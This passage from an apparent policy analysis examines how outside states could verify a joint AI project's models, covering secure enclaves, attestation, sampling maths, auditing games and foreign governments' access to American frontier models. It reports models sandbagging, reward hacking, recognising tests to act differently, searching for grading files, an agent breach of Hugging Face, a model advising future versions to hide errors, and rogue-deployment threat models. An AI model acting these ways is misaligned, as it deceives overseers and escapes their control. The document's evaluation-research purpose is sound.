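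The host has to commit to a model before it sees the tests. Luck and colleagues showed why by playing a dishonest developer who knows the test questions in advance. The developer chooses training data so that the finished model does well on those questions and badly on others, without interfering with the cryptography or swapping the model. In one experiment, the model scored over 99 percent on the auditor's questions and under 30 percent on new questions of the same kind. At least six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were wholly or partly open to this kind of attack.

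The experiments tested accuracy, fairness and privacy, which are simpler to measure than dangerous capabilities, but the same reasoning applies. If the host learns the questions, an outer-tier state can safely use them only once, and good tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive to write. An enclave that hides the questions would let the state reuse them on the next model, which may be worth more to a small state than any single result.

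### Attestation

A commitment is useful only if the visitors can tell that the model they are testing matches it. Attestation provides evidence of this match. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to produce signatures that nobody else can forge. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of the next layer before handing over control. The processor signs the list of hashes, and the visitors compare it with the list they expected.

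To know what the processor's signed report should show, the visitors need the software's source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same program from it. Otherwise they can learn from the report only that some fixed program is running. They also send a fresh random number for the processor to include in the report, which stops the host from replaying an old report.

The enclave can treat the weights in the same way. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the enclave hashes the weights once at the start, then signs a record of each computation's inputs and outputs. Someone who was not present, such as another outer-tier state, could later check that a particular model gave a particular answer.

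All of this depends on the processor manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the company that runs the computers and the company that made the processors collude against them. A bank that rents computers from Google can reasonably assume that they won't, but an outer-tier state has more reason to doubt it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the processors these systems use, are American companies, and the United States would be a founder of the project MacAskill describes. The US government could pressure the manufacturers, or might already know of a flaw in their chips.

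One possible remedy is to repeat the test on processors from several manufacturers and let each state decide which signature to trust. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Attestable Audits*, but they note that while the result becomes harder to fake, the weights and the tests become easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one of the systems. The host would probably object to an arrangement that helps the visitors at its expense.

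Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can show that the committed weights produced an answer without revealing anything else about them. Rinberg and colleagues report that for models about the size of Meta's Llama 2, such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds for each small piece of text. At 500 seconds per piece, an answer of 500 pieces would take almost three days to prove.

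*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation. The host commits to the weights and to every intermediate number in the calculation, and the verifier redoes the arithmetic along random paths through the network. Three kinds of cheating all failed across millions of paths, which is encouraging, though a cleverer kind might still succeed. Britain and Norway faced a similar difficulty when they tried to design instruments that both host and inspector could trust during nuclear warhead inspections.

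### Choosing the copies at random

The visitors may be confident about the model in the enclave but know nothing about the copies in use elsewhere. A large project would run thousands of copies of its model, and some might differ from the version it committed to. Checking every copy would be slow, but the visitors could check a random sample.

If a fraction f of the copies are different and the visitors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one different copy is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 5 percent are different, the chance that 60 checks all miss them is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, so the visitors would catch the substitution about 95 percent of the time.

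Random checks are much less likely to catch a rare substitution. If only 1 percent of the copies are different, 60 checks find one about 45 percent of the time, and the visitors would need about 300 checks to reach 95 percent. If the host used a single dangerous copy among 10,000, the visitors would have to check 9,500 to have the same chance of finding it. This last case may be the most worrying, since a project needs only a few copies of an unsafe model to do secret research with it.

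The formula also assumes that the host can't steer the sample. The host should commit to what every copy contains before anyone chooses which to test, and neither side should control the choice. Each side could commit to a secret number, then both could reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the machines. The chosen machines should produce their signed reports at once, before anyone has time to replace the model. If the visitors reach the copies through the host's network, the host could send their requests to machines it knows would pass.

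The hardest part is getting a complete list of the model's copies. If the host doesn't mention a data centre, the visitors can't select the copies there, however many checks they make. They would need an independent way to count the machines, such as records of chip purchases and electricity use, which would go well beyond testing a model.

### What people have actually run

Commercial services already use some of these components. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs language models in enclaves with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model and its instructions, and Anthropic has published its own design. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how OpenMined combines enclaves with other privacy technologies for outside researchers. The American standards agency NIST is also working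 with OpenMined to run evaluations on its software. But there are only a few examples of evaluating a secret model with secret tests, which requires two organisations to rely on the same arrangement.

In the 2024 pilot, Anthropic and the British institute used no real secrets. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

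In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that also links the test to later use. The enclave publishes a signed record that connects the result to the hashes of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the record, so the user knows that this model received that result. If a joint project adopted such a scheme, the visitors could see whether the model in service was the one they had tested, at least on machines that used the scheme.

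The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three standard tests with 500 prompts each. Their enclaves worked only with ordinary processors, not the graphics processors that normally run AI models, which made everything slow:

| | In the enclave | On a graphics processor, without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 16 bits |
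| Speed, in pieces of text per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 pieces | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave version cost about 48 times as much. At these rates, an evaluation of 100 million pieces would cost $5,800 instead of $120. Any government could afford that, but a single machine would need almost two years to finish the evaluation. Schnabl and colleagues think the overhead could be as low as five times on graphics processors with enclaves. The difference in accuracy may matter more for safety. It comes partly from compression, and a compressed model could score below the threshold for a dangerous skill even if the original would exceed it.

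The 2026 pilot is the most relevant to an outer-tier state, because one evaluator was a government body from a country that had no part in training the model. Google announced the pilot on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with private prompts meant to bring out content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, an American nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used reserve prompts from a test collection called AILuminate. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech and weapons, among other hazards.

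Trask and colleagues do not give the model's size or the pilot's cost. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it was presumably far smaller than the 2-terabyte model in the example above. They put the loss of computing speed at under 5 percent, a figure from Nvidia. If that figure holds for larger systems, lost speed is no longer a serious objection to enclaves.

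The pilot left some important gaps in the evidence, most of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Google could not rebuild Gemini from open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Nobody outside Google can fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because building it requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI and the Singapore institute therefore still had to trust Google, the model's owner, in a part of the process meant to remove the need for that trust.

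The paper also doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones that Google's customers use. The pilot was meant to keep one side's prompts and the other side's weights secret, and it is good evidence that a company and a foreign government body can agree on terms for doing that. An outer-tier state would care just as much about whether the model had been swapped for another, and the pilot offers very little evidence on that.

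A frontier model would need many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues list that as the next step. The 2024 team had already warned that a cluster of enclaves might leak information through the timing of messages between machines. Until someone runs the test on a large model, nobody will know how serious any such leak would be or how much the encrypted connections would slow the work.

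Interpretability research is further behind. A software library called NNsight already lets researchers send experiments on a model's internals to a server that holds the model. A public service called NDIF runs such experiments on open models, whose weights it doesn't need to hide because anyone can download them. The 2024 team said they might add NNsight to their enclaves, but neither they nor the 2026 team let an evaluator study activations. For now, an outer-tier state that wanted to use its entitlement to study internals would probably have to send cleared scientists to the project's site.

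Even for ordinary tests, Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review rather than hardware. A treaty could settle much of the legal work for all its members at once. Someone would still have to read the code for each new kind of test, and a state with few specialists might find that harder than writing the tests.

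## What do outside scientists find, and how far does a clean result reassure?

Suppose the project and the visiting scientists agree on secure terms, and after a month with the model they find nothing seriously wrong. How much this should reassure the scientists depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if the model had one. Researchers have started to measure that likelihood by planting flaws in models and asking other people or AI systems to find them. All of these experiments used models that companies built.

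### Searching for planted flaws

In March 2025 Anthropic published an early exercise of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted a hidden objective of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading) in a model and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique introduced in the exercise was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

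Three out of four is a good result, but it concerns one flaw in one model, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. To get reproducible figures, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 flawed models to investigate. All were altered copies of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

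The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing such an assistant. They then trained all the copies not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stricter one.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation (the target), and in most versions of the experiment it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

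| Extra tool | Access it requires | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts and outputs | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes many openings for the target to continue, outside the chat format | Prompts and outputs, with control over the format | 58.0% |
| A second AI model that gets the target to write many users' messages | Prompts and outputs, with control over the format | 53.2% |
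| A second AI model that supplies the first words of many of the target's answers | Prompts and outputs, with control over the format | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | Prompts and outputs | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the target more honest | Activations | 22.3% |

The interpretability tools were disappointing. They helped most with the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, the agent averaged 46.9 percent across the five tools that used the model's internals, against 40.2 percent with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference with the models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter training against confession, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

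An extra tool can do harm because it takes up the agent's attention. For example, the attempt to make models more honest led some of them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. In other cases the tool found a real clue that the agent failed to use. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into patterns that people can label, pointed to patterns about programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never identified the cheating.

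Tools that use a model's internals did sometimes help. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. An "activation oracle", a second model trained to describe activations in words, raised this to 14, but two of the tools that needed no access to the model's internals raised it to 15.

This is only weak evidence that a good interpretability team would be wasted on the project's models. The agent was a small model that used the tools with little skill, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it would do better with better preparation. But the experiment does suggest that a state without such a team could still achieve a good deal. Its negotiators would need to word the access terms carefully. The three best tools all count as black-box, but they require the freedom to write the start of the model's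 answer or to drop the chat format, and an ordinary chat product may not allow either.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Visitors to a joint project wouldn't know which group its model most resembled.

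### Searching for a model that underperforms

AuditBench doesn't count false alarms, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, did count them in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second group of three or four people had to say which ones. The first group could also give any of the models odd but harmless habits to make them look suspicious.

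The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on the activations. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging, though Taylor and colleagues suspect the investigators exaggerated their confidence.

| Model | What it really was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
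|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with a habit of switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first stage, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, yet said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They misjudged Cedar because it had learned to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

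Fine-tuning, which deeper access made possible, exposed Cedar. After training on a single correct answer, it performed much better on the tasks it had been failing. The investigators ran out of time before they could try this on the hacking tasks, so they lowered their suspicion of Oak when they should have raised it, and finished with two correct out of five. Later analysis suggested that with more time they would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew.

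Some of the harmless models also improved after fine-tuning, so a sudden jump is weaker evidence of a hidden skill than it might seem. But a state worried about a dangerous skill needs to know what the model can do, and the score after fine-tuning is a better guide to that than the first score. It may not need to know why the first score was low. The method worked when the example came from the same kind of task, but training on other tasks did little. To test for a skill such as weapon design, the visitors would therefore need to bring a correct solution, which is dangerous in itself. For tasks beyond any human expert, they would have no solution to bring.

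The game is too small to give reliable rates, with only ten models, counting a practice round, and one group of investigators. People trying to fool an evaluator built the sandbaggers, so these models may resemble a dishonest developer's product more than a model that started to sandbag by accident. Taylor and colleagues think an accidental sandbagger might be easier to detect, especially if it wrote down its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to the investigators' methods.

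### When the model can tell that it is a test

None of these planted flaws depended on whether the model thought it was being tested, but a real flaw might. Evaluators call the ability to detect a test evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how models can increasingly detect tests, and how some use this to appear less capable or more cooperative than they are.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend), has tracked models' ability to recognise evaluations since 2025. In one of its early tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that developers would remove some of its knowledge if it did too well on a biology exam. According to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*, Claude mentioned being evaluated in 33 percent of cases, whereas models that didn't write out their reasoning did so in 1 percent or less.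 *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness rose from 1 or 2 percent to 20.6 percent in experimental models. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also described models searching for the files that would be used to grade them. Apollo's page *Scheming research* records that in May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet observed.

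These rates come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Counting how often models write that they are being tested also misses any model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

There is fairly good evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes a training method, developed with Apollo, that cut covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising tests more often.

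Suppose a flawed model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 100 test scenarios, the chance that it misbehaves at least once is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. If it recognises 21 of them, roughly the rate that Hobbhahn reported, the chance is still 98 percent. If it recognises 80, the chance falls to 64 percent, and if it recognises 99, to 5 percent. Occasional recognition therefore does little to hide the flaw. The much greater danger is a model that recognises nearly every test, or the tests that matter most. The second case may happen sooner, because a scenario that gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic is hard to make realistic.

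Deeper access offers some ways around the problem. With access to the model's activations, scientists can try to suppress its recognition of the test and see whether its behavior changes. Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness as a reason outside evaluators need white-box access. Visitors could also study records of the model doing real work inside the project, since it would be less likely to mistake that work for a test. The entitlement to the project's own evidence could cover these records.

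Even a model that cannot recognise tests may behave differently in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much about settings other than those tested. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, says in the same article that results become less certain as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many systems working together.

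Artificial settings can also make a model look worse than it is. Researchers at UK AISI have criticised some tests for scheming, saying that people read too much into them. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says his own work doesn't deserve the criticism. A state that publicly accused the project on the basis of a contrived scenario might face the same dispute with much less goodwill to draw on.

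### Problems that arise before the final version

Most outside testing has happened shortly before release, on the final version of a model or one close to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking cybersecurity tests. Apollo Research argued in a post of 29 September 2026 that testing shortly before release could not have caught this and other recent failures like it, because such failures arose much earlier in development.

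Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (early July 2026) gives the fuller argument, which is about scheming. A scheming model can pass tests of its final version only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. Earlier in training, one of these conditions may not yet hold. For example, a half-trained model might write out a plan that the finished model would not reveal.

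The developer may even cause the change unintentionally. Its staff might notice alarming passages in the model's reasoning and train it on more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once is sensible, but if they do it every time something alarming appears, the model may learn to keep such thoughts out of the text. Evaluators of the final version would then see clean reasoning and could not tell how it came about.

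Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. Checkpoint testing is the easiest to arrange, because the project could run the outsiders' tests itself and send back the results. It would also not delay a release, since it can be done during training. However, Apollo is "very uncertain" that scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge on its own, so nobody knows what the signs would be, and a model could conceivably hide its intentions throughout training.

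The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of the two models involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Tests tied to a public release would not have covered it. As the title indicates, OpenAI also saw warning signs weeks before the breach, and an outsider with access to its records might have noticed them.

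The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fits the argument less well, because outsiders did have an opportunity to examine it shortly before the incident. Apollo tested Sol before its release and, in a published assessment dated 9 July, reported no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. That finding may still be correct, since it concerned only scheming, and only relative to other models, and OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to their efforts to complete the tests. But anyone who took it to mean that Sol was safe to use would have been badly misled.

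OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and says that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the setting mattered at least as much as the stage of development. Evaluators who gave the finished Sol a difficult hacking task, in conditions like those inside OpenAI, might have seen something similar. Apollo's claim that testing the finished model "could not" have caught the problem therefore seems too strong for Sol, although it is probably true of the tests that evaluators actually run. Apollo also has an interest in this conclusion, since it plans to carry out assessments of training.

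A later report further supports this argument. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says, citing OpenAI's published findings, that Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Checkpoints and training records can show behavior of this kind that the finished model may not. Under the pilot the article describes, Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints.

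The case for giving outer-tier states early access doesn't depend on whether models scheme. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Hobbhahn says external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". A project that used its models internally for months would expose other states to whatever those models did in that time. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals, for instance when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after significant changes to a model already in use. A treaty could adopt triggers like these without settling whether scheming is detectable.

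### What METR could conclude from four companies

The most extensive outside look at models in internal use is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

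METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Tests of the models can provide evidence about means and motive, but opportunity depends on each company's security and monitoring, which METR could hardly have assessed without the companies' own information.

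It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust, that is, hard for the company to detect and shut down. This conclusion covers whole companies and gives a reason why the danger was limited, so it is much more informative than a statement that one model had passed a set of tests. An outer-tier state would find a report like this on the joint project very useful.

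The reassuring part depends on what the models could not yet do, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Similarly, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, mainly because other evidence suggested that the model wasn't capable of it. Evidence that a model lacks an ability is easier to trust than evidence that it wouldn't use one it has, but it goes out of date as models improve. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stop being true.

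METR also acknowledges limits on what readers can infer from its report. Any of the four companies could have left the exercise without explanation before approving the use of its confidential information. All four stayed, but if a company with something to hide had left, the report would have covered only the remaining companies and made the industry look better than it deserved.

### What is a clean result worth?

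A hypothetical example shows how much a clean result should change a state's mind. Of 100 models, 20 have a serious flaw, and a test catches 30 percent of the flawed models and never raises a false alarm. It therefore catches 6 flawed models and misses 14. Those 14 pass along with the 80 sound models, so 14 of the 94 models with clean results are flawed. A clean result lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 20 percent to about 15 percent.

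| Share of flaws the test catches | Flawed models it misses | Models with a clean result | Chance that one of these is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 18% |
| 30% | 14 | 94 | 15% |
| 60% | 8 | 88 | 9% |
| 90% | 2 | 82 | 2% |

If p is the chance of a flaw before the test and c is the share of flaws that the test catches, the chance after a clean result is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc). A weak test hardly changes the chance, however carefully the visitors carry it out. Suppose the chance was about 20 percent before the test. If the visitors did as well as the agent in AuditBench with its best tool, which found 58 percent of planted behaviours, a clean result would lower that chance to nearly 10 percent. At the average rate for the hardest models, it would lower it only to 16 percent.

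How far a clean result reassures a state also depends on how likely the state thought a flaw was beforehand. A state that thought a flaw as likely as not would still put the chance of one at 41 percent after a clean result from the 30 percent test. A trusting state and a suspicious one could therefore read the same report and still disagree. After a clean result from the 90 percent test, even the suspicious state would put the chance at only 9 percent.

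Running many weak tests can help a great deal, but only if they fail for different reasons. Ten independent tests that each catch 30 percent of flaws would together miss fewer than 3 percent, and ten clean results would reduce the original 20 percent to less than 1 percent. If all ten miss the same flaws, for instance because the model detects that it is being tested, the last nine add nothing. Several outer-tier states would therefore learn more by pooling different methods than by each repeating the standard evaluations.

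False alarms make a test even less reliable. If the 30 percent test also flagged one sound model in ten, it would flag 6 flawed models and 8 sound ones, so more than half of its alarms would be mistaken. In the first stage of the sandbagging game, the investigators flagged every harmless model and cleared only one model, which was a sandbagger.

### Measuring how much the visitors miss

Visitors rarely know what share of flaws they would catch. They know how many tests they ran and how hard they tried, but they can't infer from either what they missed. They could estimate the share they would catch by using the method of the auditing games. Someone would plant various flaws in copies of the project's model and mix these with copies that had none. The visitors would examine all the copies by their usual methods, without knowing which were which.

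Suppose the visitors found 12 of 20 planted flaws. The best estimate of their catch rate would be 60 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. If the real model had a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw before they examined it, a clean result would lower that chance to between 5 and 14 percent. That range is wide, but far better than having no estimate. The copies without flaws would show how often the visitors raised false alarms.

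The project shouldn't choose the flaws on its own, because it could plant easy ones and make a poor inspection look thorough. Scientists from another outer-tier state could choose and plant them if they had permission to fine-tune the model. The work is manageable. When Sheshadri and colleagues taught behaviours through conversations, they used 6,000 for each behaviour, half of which were ordinary conversations to keep the model behaving normally the rest of the time. The method of planting strongly affected their results, so the scientists should use more than one.

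A catch rate for planted flaws may still overstate how well the visitors would find real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves traces that make a planted flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually. Catching a flaw that appears in every setting also doesn't show that the visitors could catch a model that behaves well only during tests, so some of the planted flaws should disappear when there are signs that the model is being tested. If the visitors can't catch those, they should give much less weight to clean results from behavioural tests.

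### Partial access still finds real faults

One could object that this expects too much of the visitors, who can report a fault without knowing their catch rate. In the example above, a clean result from the test that catches 30 percent of flaws reassures almost nobody, but the test still finds 6 of the 20 flawed models. Repairing those 6 would cut the number of flawed models by almost a third. On this view, an outer-tier state should accept whatever access it can get and start looking.

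Experience with company models supports the reply. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a serious weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before the model's release. That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new faults in the company's internal monitoring.

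Reviewers can also find faults by reading documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to be much evidence about the risk. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but thought the report's evidence for it was inadequate. A state that had read only Anthropic's report would have reached the same conclusion for poor reasons, and might have kept trusting the same kind of survey for the next model.

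The reply is right that looking is valuable, but that value depends on the project repairing what the visitors find and not treating the absence of further findings as proof of safety. The repairs need checking too. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults in both cases, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, and METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary. An outer-tier state would need the right to test again after a repair, since a failed repair would leave it exposed to a fault that everyone else believed was gone.

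## Which governments have obtained access to other countries' models, and what could they do with it?

Scientists can't test a model, or retest it after a repair, without access to it. In 2026 Britain and the European Union both sought access to models that American companies had trained. This is the nearest real case to an outer-tier state's position, because both faced the risks of these models but had no part in training them. However, the developers were private companies that could choose their own partners, and no treaty guaranteed anyone access.

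### Who got which model

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it says can find security flaws better than most people. It did not release the model publicly, but shared it with 12 American technology companies and another 40 organisations through Project Glasswing. UK AISI published its own test results the following week, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

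Other European governments got much less access. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the agency would join Project Glasswing. The same month, the US government restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) quotes a European Commission statement of 1 July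 that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" after the US restrictions.

On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra only a week earlier, whereas ENISA got access to a Mythos model five months after Anthropic's first announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic would say which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency had.

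By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which it released to approved partners on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received it, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The institute later said, in a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic's reason for withholding the model is less certain. It said publicly that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, but it gave UK AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV Profit.

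On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's two sources, one of them a senior administration official, were anonymous, as was the British official who confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies declined to comment and that the White House did not reply.

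On 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, the Telegraph reported that Britain had its access back. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan spoke of having worked to "retain" it.

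His announcement is weaker evidence of a reversal than it sounds, because the only model he named is Google's, while the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI provided better evidence about OpenAI on 1 December, when it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither announcement names an Anthropic model.

### Why some got in and others did not

The senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. The concern is reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in software can find them in American government systems, and repairs take time. But it supports a head start of a few weeks or months better than a long exclusion.

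The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But UK AISI published results on Mythos Preview in April, and the Cabinet Office says it tested Astra before the public release in September. This is consistent with the official's account only if American reviewers went first each time.

National advantage may also have been a factor. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thinks any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist turn among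 American AI companies.

The case for British access is that the risks are shared and Britain has the competence to help. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States also loses safety information by keeping the British out.

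Technical competence probably explains much of what happened in April. The Decoder argues that Anthropic was willing to cooperate with Europe, having signed the EU's Code of Practice, but that the EU had no body able to work with it at the same technical level as UK AISI. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic had no binding duties in the EU because it had not put the model on the market there. These are outsiders' readings of Anthropic's choice, and both could be true.

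UK AISI was no less capable in September than in April, so competence can't explain what happened in September. The American government's attitude had changed. American restrictions also stalled ENISA's access to Mythos 5 in the summer, after the company had agreed to it. The companies still had some choice, since OpenAI gave ENISA access to Astra within days while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5. But the developer's home government could apparently stop access that the developer was willing to give.

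ENISA has also tested models from Mistral, a French company, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). No foreign government was in a position to object. But a state worried about the most capable models learns little about them from testing a domestic one.

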